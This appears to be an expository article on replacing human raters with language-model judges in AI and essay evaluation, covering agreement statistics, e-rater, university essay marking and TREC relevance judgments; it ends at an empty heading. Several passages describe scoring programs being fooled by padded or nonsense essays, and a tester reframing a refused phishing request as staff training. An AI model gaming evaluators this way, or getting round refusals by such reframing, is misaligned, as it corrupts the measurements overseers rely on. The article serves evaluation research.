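# Replacing Human Raters and Operators in AI Evaluation While Keeping Results Comparable

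## What human raters, interlocutors and operators contribute, and how agreement is measured

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system tasks and scores what it does. A program can do the scoring when every question has one known right answer. Essays, medical advice and long conversations with customers have no single right answer to check against, so developers and researchers have relied on people. Since about 2023, they have increasingly replaced those people with language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text). Each replacement raises the questions of whether the new method measures what the people measured and whether its scores are comparable with the older ones.

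People do three jobs in AI evaluations. A *rater* scores, labels or ranks a system's output, as when a physician rates a chatbot's answer about chest pain from 1 to 5. An *interlocutor* converses with the system as a customer or patient would. For example, a volunteer might play an airline passenger who wants to change a booking but has lost the reference number. An *operator* runs the test and chooses each probe based on what the system just did. For example, a safety tester whose request for a phishing email is refused might ask again, saying the email is for staff training. A language model that does the rater's job is a *judge model*, and one that does the interlocutor's job is a *user simulator*.

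Agreement statistics fit raters better than interlocutors or operators, because the three roles affect a score in different ways. A rater supplies the standard for judging an output that already exists, so a researcher can give the same output to a person and a judge model and compare their verdicts item by item. An interlocutor supplies half of the conversation that a rater later scores, and an operator decides what to test. Replacing either one changes the system's inputs and therefore its replies, so researchers can compare only overall results.

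Cost and speed drive much of the shift from human raters to judge models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the use of judge models to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which listed scale and fast iteration among their advantages. In the 2026 study, 21 judge models produced about 541,000 judgments within five weeks, at list prices between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

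A human panel is also hard to reassemble a year later. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health-care studies in which people rated language models' answers. In 47 of them the panel had at most five members, and in 22 it had only one or two. If one of two clinicians has left by the time next year's model arrives, the panel loses half its raters, along with that person's sense of what separates a 3 from a 4. A language model with frozen weights can in principle apply the same standard next year, but Norman and colleagues point out that commercial providers change the models they host, sometimes without notice.

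### Reliability, validity and comparability

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated measurements or different raters give the same result. *Validity* is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Comparability* means that equal scores from two dates or two methods indicate equal performance. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. Comparability is closely related to "parallel forms" reliability in psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) describes this kind of reliability as holding when two versions of a test measure the same thing consistently.

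A method can be highly reliable and still lack validity. Norman and colleagues showed judge models pairs of answers in both orders, repeating each comparison several times. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave nearly the same verdicts on every run (a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect). But it favoured answers in one position, and the first-placed answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a judge unaffected by order. High repeatability was easy to achieve because all runs used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

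Single measurements can also be unreliable while a large number of them supports a sound conclusion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, worked with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see the answers of two anonymous models and pick the better one. For 23 pairs of models between which users had a clear favourite, they drew random samples of votes and checked how many it took before a sample pointed to that favourite at least 95% of the time. Twenty-five votes sufficed for 15 pairs, seven pairs needed 50, and one needed 100. A single vote says little about which model users prefer, and a hundred say a good deal. (Whether users prefer the more accurate answer is a separate question of validity, and more votes will not settle it.)

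Two methods can each be reasonable on their own and still produce scores that aren't comparable. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, a panel of three judge models scored answers 0.21 points lower on average than three people did. This gap may not matter in a series that the judge models have scored from the start. But adding their scores to an older series of human ratings would make every system appear to drop by about a fifth of a point, even if no system had changed. Methods for linking old scores to new ones are meant to remove such shifts.

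Scores can also be comparable without measuring what they are meant to measure. For example, a laboratory might score medical advice every quarter with the same frozen judge model, which actually gives higher scores to polished prose. The scores would be comparable across quarters as measures of prose, but they would not show that the advice had become safer.

### Statistics of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to grasp and flattering when one label dominates, because two raters who both say "pass" most of the time will often coincide whatever they have read. *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

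κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative below that.

The table shows two ways that two raters can agree on 90 of 100 answers when labelling each one pass or fail.

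| | Mostly passes | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both raters fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first rater passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater passes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

When most answers pass, raters often agree by chance. Two raters who each passed 90 of 100 answers at random would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. The actual raters agree on 90%, which is 8 of the 18 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 0.44. With an even split of passes and fails, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 40/50 = 0.80. The lower kappa reflects a real disagreement that matters if the test is meant to find bad answers, because the second rater failed only five of the ten answers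 that the first rater failed.

*Macro F1*, in the last row, also reveals the same weakness. It treats one rater as the reference. For each label, it takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the other rater's uses of the label that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's uses that the other rater found). It then averages over labels, giving rare labels the same weight as common ones. In the example where most answers pass, F1 is 0.94 for "pass" and 0.50 for "fail", so macro F1 is 0.72.

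Published figures show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the judge models closest to the human ratings reached 79% raw agreement, while kappa between people and models ran from 0.34 to 0.44. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports an extreme case of 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.00 on a handful of open-ended mathematics answers, and attributes the zero to lopsided labels. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one rater gives every item the same label, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. A kappa of zero can therefore mean that the items varied too little to test the raters.

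Kappas from data sets with different pass rates are therefore hard to compare. Under the usual verbal scale, the Landis–Koch convention, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", but the scale rests on its inventors' opinion and does not account for pass rates. Kappas are also hard to compare with raw agreement figures from other studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median raw agreement of 0.83 between judge models and experts over 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 over ten, but the two sets of studies differ, so the small gap between the medians does not measure the effect of correcting for chance. Some researchers have dropped kappa, including Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), who switched in *Judging the Judges* to Scott's pi, a closely related statistic that computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels.

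On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* charges each disagreement by the square of its distance:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Quadratic-weighted kappa compares O, the observed share of items that received score i from one rater and j from the other, with E, the share expected by chance. A disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the statistic to compare a judge model with experts in scoring the structure of proposed laws. The model came within one level of the experts' combined score on 98.5% of 135 examples, and weighted kappa was 0.84. Kappa can stay high when a judge makes small errors that all point the same way. If human scores are spread evenly from 1 to 9 on a ten-point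 scale and a judge model scores every item one point higher, exact agreement is zero but quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.93.

*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled randomly among the items. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with either unordered labels or ordered scores. The three judge models in M-GATE gave identical scores on 59% of 300 items and scores within one point of each other on 92%, and the ordinal version of alpha was 0.82.

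For numerical scores researchers often report an *intraclass correlation*, the share of all variance in the scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error))

This "absolute agreement" form counts a rater's constant strictness as error, while a "consistency" form leaves out the rater term and so does not. A reader needs to know which form a paper used. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) computed intraclass correlations for a panel of 12 people and a panel of six judge models, and warns of a "reliability illusion" in which pooled values hid large differences between benchmarks and between individual judge models.

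*Kendall's tau* (τ) measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order (C), minus the number they put in opposite orders (D), divided by the total number of pairs: τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), where n is the number of systems. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means two pairs are reversed, 0.67 means six, and 0.17 means fifteen.

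### Single items, average scores and rankings

A judge model can agree with people about single items, about the average score of a system, or about the order of several systems (*system-level agreement*). Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the others. For example, suppose people pass 80 of 100 answers from system A and 76 of 100 from system B.

- A judge model that errs on only ten of the 200 answers, each time by failing a good answer from A, agrees with people on 95% of items. It scores A at 70 and B at 76, and so reverses the ranking.
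- A judge model that fails 20 good answers from each system agrees on 80% of items and puts both averages 20 points too low. The ranking survives.
- A judge model that fails 15 good answers from A and passes 15 bad ones gets A's average exactly right, with 30 of the 100 single verdicts wrong.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and errors that affect every system equally cancel in a ranking. Errors concentrated on one system do not cancel in either, even if there are few of them.

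In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 as a judge model was on average only 1.12 percentage points stricter than the human expert, but its scores for individual responses differed from the expert's by an average of 10.21 points. Thakur and colleagues had judge models mark nine systems' answers to trivia questions. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement still gave a system a score that was more than ten points off. Ranking the systems was easier than scoring them accurately. A simple program that only checks whether the response contains the reference answer reached a Scott's pi of 0.64, far below the human raters. It marked the systems too strictly, but ranked them almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.99).

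Measured agreement between people and judge models depends partly on whether ratings are averaged. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and judge models rate the behaviour of 25 language models. For guardedness, the correlation between human and judge-model ratings rose from 0.60 on single responses to 0.78 on model averages. For deference, it was 0.14 on single responses, and the paper describes agreement as poor even after averaging. Averaging removes noise, but it cannot help much where the judge model and the people apply different definitions of a trait.

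Judges that agree weakly with people on individual items cannot be relied on to rank systems well. Han and Kim had five judge models decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. Kappa with the users' votes was low, from 0.05 to 0.30. For the rankings, tau ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The median was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had predicted. The study is small, and they add that tau over nine systems cannot by itself separate systematic errors from random ones.

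A judge model's bias leaves a ranking unchanged only if it is about equal for all systems. M-GATE assumes this when it treats the 0.21-point offset as harmless to its rankings, but that offset is an average and may differ between models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge model scored outputs from the GPT family 0.33 points above the human raters and outputs from the Claude family 0.15 points above them. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). If it is real, a GPT model that human raters place less than 0.18 points below a Claude model would rank above it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a stronger case from search engines, where judge models severely underrated systems that do not use language models. Past agreement on rankings is the least reliable guide for new kinds of systems, which are also the ones for which rankings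 matter most.

The choice of level also affects which judge model looks best. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked judge models by their agreement with people on single items and again by the system rankings they produced, and the two orders differed substantially on the same data. Evaluators therefore have to test a replacement at the level where they will use its scores.

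### The human-human baseline

A judge model's agreement with human raters is usually compared with the *human-human baseline*, the agreement between two human raters on the same items, because people do not agree perfectly either. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable conduct by chatbots, a judge model agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71). The annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76), so the judge model did nearly as well as another annotator would have. The best judge model in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test scored higher, with a Scott's pi of about 0.88, but fell clearly short of the 0.96 that the human raters reached. Han and Kim's kappas of 0.05 to 0.30 have no such baseline, because only one user voted on each comparison.

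The human-human baseline has to match the model-human comparison in whether it uses individual raters or panel averages. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does this by computing kappa between the judge model and each of three annotators, averaging the three values, and comparing the result with a human-human kappa of 0.801. M-GATE compares the correlation between the mean of three judge models and the mean of three people (0.78) with the correlation between single human raters (about 0.71), and describes the panel's agreement as at least as high. But a mean of three raters contains less noise than one rater's score. Under the standard Spearman–Brown formula for averaging interchangeable raters, if individuals correlate at 0.71, two separate three-person panels would correlate at about 0.88. By this estimate, the judge models agreed with the human panel less than a second human panel would have. Formal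 tests of replacement, which also allow for sampling error, have to specify whether the model replaces an individual rater or a panel.

Judge models sometimes agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two judge models compare research ideas. Two people gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, a person and a judge model about 64%, and the two judge models 82%. Verdicts directly contradicted each other in at most 10% of cases in every pairing, and many of the disagreements between people and judge models came from ties. The judge models' higher agreement may therefore come from handling ties more consistently rather than from judging ideas better.

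Matching the human-human baseline on the same statistic does not establish that a judge model is a valid replacement. In the earlier example, two raters each pass 50 of 100 answers, with a raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.80. A judge model that passes the same 50 answers as the first rater, plus ten that this rater failed, has the same raw agreement and kappa with that rater. The two people disagreed five times in each direction, so their pass rates were equal, but the judge model's ten disagreements all go in one direction, and it reports a pass rate of 60% where the rater found 50%. Agreement statistics mostly count disagreements and reveal little about their direction, so a study of replacement should also report the average signed difference.

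Such bias is common, and it goes beyond judge models' well-known preference for long answers or their own maker's style. Four of the five judge models in the Arabic benchmark gave higher scores than the expert. Most of that benchmark's criteria describe faults, so a lenient judge model overlooks faults and understates the error rate, which the benchmark is meant to measure. A second judge model offers little protection against this. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models that scored answers 23 and 9.5 points above the human raters on average, and their scores correlated more closely with each other than with the human scores.

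People can also share an error. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic an answer was for patients. Two clinicians may agree closely and both misjudge what a patient would understand, and a judge model that matched them perfectly would repeat the mistake. The baseline is also specific to the items on which it was measured. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another, and that its users must re-examine its validity whenever the context changes. A new generation of systems, with longer answers and different mistakes, is arguably such a change, even when the judge model, its prompt and the questions stay the same.

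## Essay scoring by machine in place of a human rater

Testing agencies had to automate essay scoring while keeping scores comparable long before language models could judge text. Comparability matters because a university may have to choose between applicants who took the same admissions test in different years. The agencies turned to programs because they had so many essays to score. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study, in 2012, and that each wrote two essays.

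### How e-rater scores an essay

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, began scoring essays with a program called *e-rater* in 1999. The program measures features that tend to go with good writing and combines them into a score, without interpreting the essay. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the usual way to build such a program. Developers take a few hundred human-scored essays on one question, look for the measurable features that best predict those scores, and fit a statistical model that weights the features.

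The first version of e-rater drew on more than 60 features, and the selection varied from question to question. Version 2 used a small fixed set:

- the rates of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and of faults of style, per word of text
- organisation, which compares the essay with a five-paragraph model (an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion)
- development, the average length of those parts
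- the complexity of the vocabulary, and how well it fits the question.

The program finds grammatical errors by looking for pairs of adjacent words that appear far less often in edited text than chance would predict. None of this requires understanding the argument. But with a fixed set of features, one model could score every question in a test, so a score's meaning no longer depended on which question a candidate got.

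ETS used e-rater alongside human raters in two ways. In the TOEFL iBT, an English test for people applying to universities, the reported essay score combined a human score with e-rater's. In the GRE, only human scores counted, and e-rater's served as a check. In both tests, Zhang explains, ETS added human raters when the two scores differed by more than a preset amount. Suppose the limit is one point and a human rater gives a GRE essay a 4. If e-rater gives it 3.6, the reported score is 4. If e-rater gives it 2.3, another person reads the essay.

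The GRE design protects comparability better, because e-rater's severity affects only which essays get a second reading. In a combined score with equal weights, a program that is half a point too lenient raises every essay's score by a quarter of a point. Neither design catches a mistake that the person and the program both make.

### The 2012 acceptance criteria

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out what a program should achieve before it scores a high-stakes test alongside people. Its numerical criteria became common practice, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023).

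| Criterion | Threshold | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-weighted kappa between program and human rater | at least 0.70 | Scores that follow human judgement too loosely |
| Loss against the human-human baseline | less than 0.10 | A program that reaches 0.70 where a second person would do much better |
| Standardised mean difference, all candidates | less than 0.15 | General leniency or severity |
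| Standardised mean difference, each subgroup | less than 0.10 | Leniency to one group that severity to another cancels out |

The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size means the program accounts for about half the variance in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). That is low for a question on which people agree closely. If two people reach a kappa of 0.88 with each other and the program reaches 0.74 with either of them, the program passes the first test but fails the second.

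The standardised mean difference is the program's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. It detects uniform shifts in scores that weighted kappa can miss. Subgroups need a separate limit because a program that overscores half the candidates by 0.12 standard deviations and underscores the other half by the same amount has an overall difference of zero.

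Besides agreement, Williamson and his co-authors wanted their framework to cover evidence that the program suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures and generalize across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences for candidates are acceptable.

A program can also meet the agreement criteria while missing part of what raters value. Because it makes no random slips, it can still agree with a human rater nearly as well as a second person does. An essay's *true score* is the average it would get from a very large number of raters. If two raters correlate at r, and the program correlates with the true score at ρ, then the program correlates with a single rater at ρ√r. For example, if two raters correlate at 0.80 and the program correlates with either of them at 0.72, the program passes with a loss of only 0.08, if we treat these correlations as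 kappas. But ρ is then 0.72/√0.80 ≈ 0.80, which leaves about 35% of the variance in true scores unaccounted for. Much of the corresponding error in human scores is noise that evens out over several essays, whereas the program's error may recur in every essay by the same candidate.

Casabianca and colleagues therefore examined a statistic that compares the program with the true score directly, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

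PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

PRMSE measures how well the program's score, M, predicts the true score, T. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a program that does no better than giving every essay the average score. One test item in the paper had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but a PRMSE of 0.25. Estimating PRMSE requires a sample of responses with at least two human ratings each, and there was no accepted threshold for it when the paper was written.

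### Trend scoring and drift

All of these statistics compare a program with people at one point in time, but raters tend to apply their criteria differently as time passes, which is called *rater drift*. Agencies look for it with *trend scoring*, in which they mix a sample of papers from an earlier year with the new ones and have this year's raters score them without knowing which are which. The old papers have not changed, so any shift in their average score comes from the raters.

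For example, suppose candidates averaged 3.60 last year and 3.50 this year. This year's raters also score a representative sample of last year's papers and give them an average of 3.45, where the original raters gave 3.60. This year's raters are therefore 0.15 points stricter. On last year's standard, the new candidates would have averaged 3.65, a slight improvement even though the raw average fell. This correction assumes that the raters are stricter by the same amount at every level, which the agency can check by comparing weak and strong papers separately. If the shift is large, the agency can also retrain the raters and have them score the new papers again.

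An unaltered program passes this check automatically, since it gives an old paper the same score every time. This is a real advantage over a human panel, but a limited one. If candidates have since learned to write the kind of essay that the program overrates, rescoring old papers will not reveal it, because the candidates who wrote them did so before this was known.

A retrained program is in effect a new rater, so the check matters again. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, used an automated model to mark a national writing assessment in May 2026, and retrains the model after each assessment event. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, compared the model's scores with blind human marks from two events. Exact agreement on the four marking criteria rose from 72.7% in the 2025 event to 79.6% in the 2026 event, while average weighted kappa stayed at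 0.76.

Dong and Darr think retraining may have helped, but they point out that the questions, students, human marking and selection of scripts also differed between the two events. In both, NZQA had deliberately picked scripts likely to be hard to mark. Scoring one frozen set of scripts with both versions of the model would isolate the effect of retraining, and anchor audits of judge models use the same idea. The review also shows why total scores should be broken down by criterion. Weighted kappa was 0.87 for total scores in 2026, but it fell below 0.70 on three of the four tasks for accuracy, the criterion that covers grammar, spelling and punctuation.

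### What high agreement can hide

Attali and Burstein cite the common finding that scores based on essay length alone can agree with human scores almost as well as human raters agree with each other. They conclude that comparable agreement on single essays is not enough to validate a scoring program, so they compared scores across essays that the same people had written on different questions. By this test, the scoring program e-rater was more reliable than human raters, and its scores correlated almost perfectly with human scores after correction for unreliability. Both authors worked for ETS, but the more important limitation is probably that these were ordinary essays by people trying to write well.

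Machine and human scores can differ widely on essays written to fool the program. In a 2001 experiment that Zhang recounts, e-rater gave its highest score to a very long text that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it their lowest. ETS fixed that fault, but Zhang warned that sophisticated words and long memorised passages might still earn candidates extra marks. Les Perelman and his team later built the BABEL generator, which produces impressive-sounding nonsense. According to a National Education Policy Center commentary that is openly hostile to machine scoring, scoring programs consistently gave BABEL's output high marks.

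No agreement statistic from ordinary scripts would have predicted either result. The program measured features such as length and rare words rather than quality itself. These features correlate with quality when candidates are simply trying to write a good essay, but not once they start writing for the program.

Differences between groups of candidates can reveal a narrow construct even when no one cheats. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined GRE essays from demographic groups for which e-rater's average score differed notably from the human average. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth's summary, e-rater seemed less severe on language than the human raters. The human raters also appeared to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a person might refuse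 a high score to any essay that ignores the question, but in a weighted sum, fluency can compensate. If groups differ in their typical mix of strengths, the gap between human and machine scores will then vary by group, even if overall agreement is high.

In New Zealand, however, Dong and Darr found no substantial differences in agreement by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group. But close agreement can also mean that a program has learned the raters' biases.

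### Language models marking university essays

Language models can respond to an essay's argument, which e-rater could not, but the largest recent test among British universities suggests that they still have these problems. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, a Cambridge-led team compared the marks of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) with the official marks of 761 undergraduate psychology essays. The team tried 27 prompts on each model, varying the detail of the marking criteria, the information given about the usual spread of marks, and the steps for reaching a mark. They kept the best prompt for each model and combined the three models' marks in a weighted average.

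| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks (of 100) | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The report's summary rounds the agreement on degree class to 35–65%. Every weighted kappa is below the 0.70 set by the 2012 criteria. Human markers also agree only moderately on long essays. The Cambridge figure is close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers, and the other two are lower. The spread between universities is perhaps the most useful result, because it means a good figure from one institution is weak evidence about another.

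The models were consistent when they re-marked 100 essays over five days. Claude and Gemini gave identical marks at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The three models also agreed with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.91) more than with the human markers. They gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences or a wider vocabulary, features that had almost no relation to the human marks. These effects were small, but the same features made e-rater easy to fool.

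The models' marks also clustered towards the middle of the scale. On average, every model gave several marks fewer to essays that people had given 75, and several more to essays that people had given 50. Suppose a model keeps only 60% of each essay's distance from a mark of 60. A 75 becomes 69, which turns a First into an Upper Second, and a 45 becomes 51, which turns a Third into a Lower Second. The ranking of the essays stays the same. If the cohort's average is 60, it does not change either, so the test for mean differences does not detect the problem.

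Some of this pull toward the middle would appear with any second marker. Human marks are partly luck, so an essay with a very high mark has usually been lucky as well as good, and a second marking will tend to lower it. The spread of the marks is better evidence. OpRaise divided the spread of each model's marks by the spread of the human marks and got ratios from 0.47 (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham). But even a marker with no random error would show a narrower spread than a single human marker, by a factor of √r, where r is the correlation between two human markers. If r were 0.65, the factor would be 0.81. On that assumption, Claude's ratio at Nottingham shows no real pull, while Gemini's at Cambridge is far too low for noise in the human marks to explain.

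Telling the models the usual distribution of marks and instructing them to correct for the bias did not remove it. Averaging the three models' marks did not help either, because all three erred in the same direction. The pattern also appeared outside psychology. Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays, and Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that weak essays tended to gain marks and strong ones to lose them. Stretching the marks back out might restore the spread, but it would also enlarge the models' errors.

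OpRaise also warns that once a university has moved staff and money away from human marking, it may struggle to keep collecting good-quality human marks. Without them, it would have nothing to check the next model against.

### AI judges that compare two essays

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, mostly in England, gave up on having language models mark essays one at a time. It uses *comparative judgement*, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a scale from about 300 to 700. According to the company's *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, marks that a language model gave to single essays had a correlation of only 0.5 with the same pupils' results on another assessment, compared with 0.7 or more for human comparative judgement.

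In the first trial, in 2025, the AI judges agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the previous human-judged assessment for that age group, people had agreed with each other 87% of the time, as Schools Week reported. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports 83% agreement in a later, much larger round, with about 70,000 pieces of writing and 133,983 human decisions. In only 324 of those decisions (0.24%) did people disagree with the AI judges by more than 80 points on the scale. Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment*, which looks back after a year, reports agreement of 82–83% between AI judges and people and about 85% between people. With two options and chance agreement at 50%, 83% and 85% correspond to kappas of 0.66 and 0.70, a small drop when AI judges replace people.

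No More Marking explains that it builds a scale from all the judgements, most of them by AI, and counts a human decision as agreement if the person chose the piece that ended up higher. Because pooling reduces noise, the 83% is probably higher than the rate at which an individual AI judge would agree with a human on the same pair, but it does describe the scores that schools receive.

More independent evidence comes from about 23,000 pupils who took a Year 3 assessment after a Year 2 one that only people had judged. Both the AI-judged and the human-judged Year 3 scores correlated highly with the earlier results. The average score was 493 both in schools that chose AI judges and in schools that chose human ones, but the standard deviation was 39 in the AI-judged group and 46 in the human-judged group. The narrower AI-judged spread could be the pull towards the middle again, although a judge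 who only picks a winner has no middle mark to give. Random human errors would also widen the human-judged spread, and since schools chose their own method, the two groups of pupils may have differed. The company says it does not know the reason. In history, where content counts for more, agreement fell to 77%.

No More Marking recommends that people make 10% of the judgements, which is enough for a person to see every piece of writing twice. This has already proved useful for catching transcription errors. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the model that transcribes the handwriting before judging sometimes improves the child's text. People looking at the original can spot these changes, which are invisible to an AI judge that sees only the transcription.

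The company's claim that the AI has been right in every major disagreement deserves some caution, because the company sells this service and its own staff review the disagreements. Christodoulou and Wheadon also say they have found no systematic way to trick the AI judges, but they list adversarial tests as future work, along with studying whether teaching will change once pupils know that an AI is judging them. E-rater also agreed well with human raters, and people found its worst failures only when they deliberately tried to cause them.

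## Search engine evaluation with language models in place of relevance assessors

Raters have a less demanding task in evaluating a search engine than in marking an essay. The rater, whom search researchers call an *assessor*, reads a query and a document and decides how relevant the document is. Researchers have studied for decades how much evaluation results depend on who the assessor is, largely through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs.

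### How TREC scores a search system

Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, describe the usual procedure:

1. NIST fixes a collection of documents and a set of *topics*, which are statements of what a searcher wants to know.
2. Each team runs its search system on every topic and submits a ranked list of documents for each. One system's full set of lists is a *run*.
3. For each topic, NIST merges the top documents (the first 20, say) from many runs into a *pool*.
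4. A human assessor grades every document in the pool. Most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts.
5. A program scores each run against these grades and averages its scores over all topics.

A common score is nDCG, which rewards a system for putting the most relevant documents first. In its usual form it is

nDCG@k = (1/Z) Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k

where gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i and Z is the sum that the best possible ordering would earn. A perfect list scores 1.

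The grades form an answer key that researchers can reuse for years to test new systems. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, so a new system might lose points for finding good documents that no earlier system found. Justin Zobel tested for this by taking each run, removing the relevant documents that only it had found from the key, and rescoring it. On one early collection, those documents had raised a run's score by only 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. Pooling becomes less reliable when the pool is small relative to the collection.

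Human relevance judgments are expensive. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) reports that a typical TREC track, which tests one kind of search task, needs about six contractors for two to four weeks, plus training and software.

### Why disagreement between assessors hardly changes the ranking

Assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, and the same assessor may decide differently on another day. Ellen Voorhees found in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000) that these differences mostly do not undermine comparisons between systems. NIST's slide *Consistency* gives a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between system rankings based on different sets of judgments, so two sets put only about 3% of system pairs in opposite orders on average. The result also held for other queries, other scores and other kinds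 of assessors. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a similar figure, 0.963, for TREC's later test of question answering, in which each answer key relied on single judges.

The ranking of systems is stable across assessors because much of their disagreement cancels out over topics. Suppose changing the assessor typically shifts the score difference between two systems by 0.10 on a topic, in either direction. If the shifts are independent, the average over 25 topics moves by only about 0.10/√25 = 0.02. But if a judge model is biased towards one system by 0.05 on every topic, the average is off by 0.05 however many topics there are. TREC traditionally has each topic's author grade its documents, so one assessor's quirks affect only a few topics, whereas a single judge model grades every topic and its biases can affect them all.

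Even random grades can produce a shared error. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues marked randomly chosen documents from the pools as relevant, and the best systems looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random picks favoured documents that many systems had retrieved. The test therefore rewarded systems for retrieving the same documents as the others, and the best systems scored poorly because they found relevant documents that the others missed.

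### UMBRELA and the 2024 comparison

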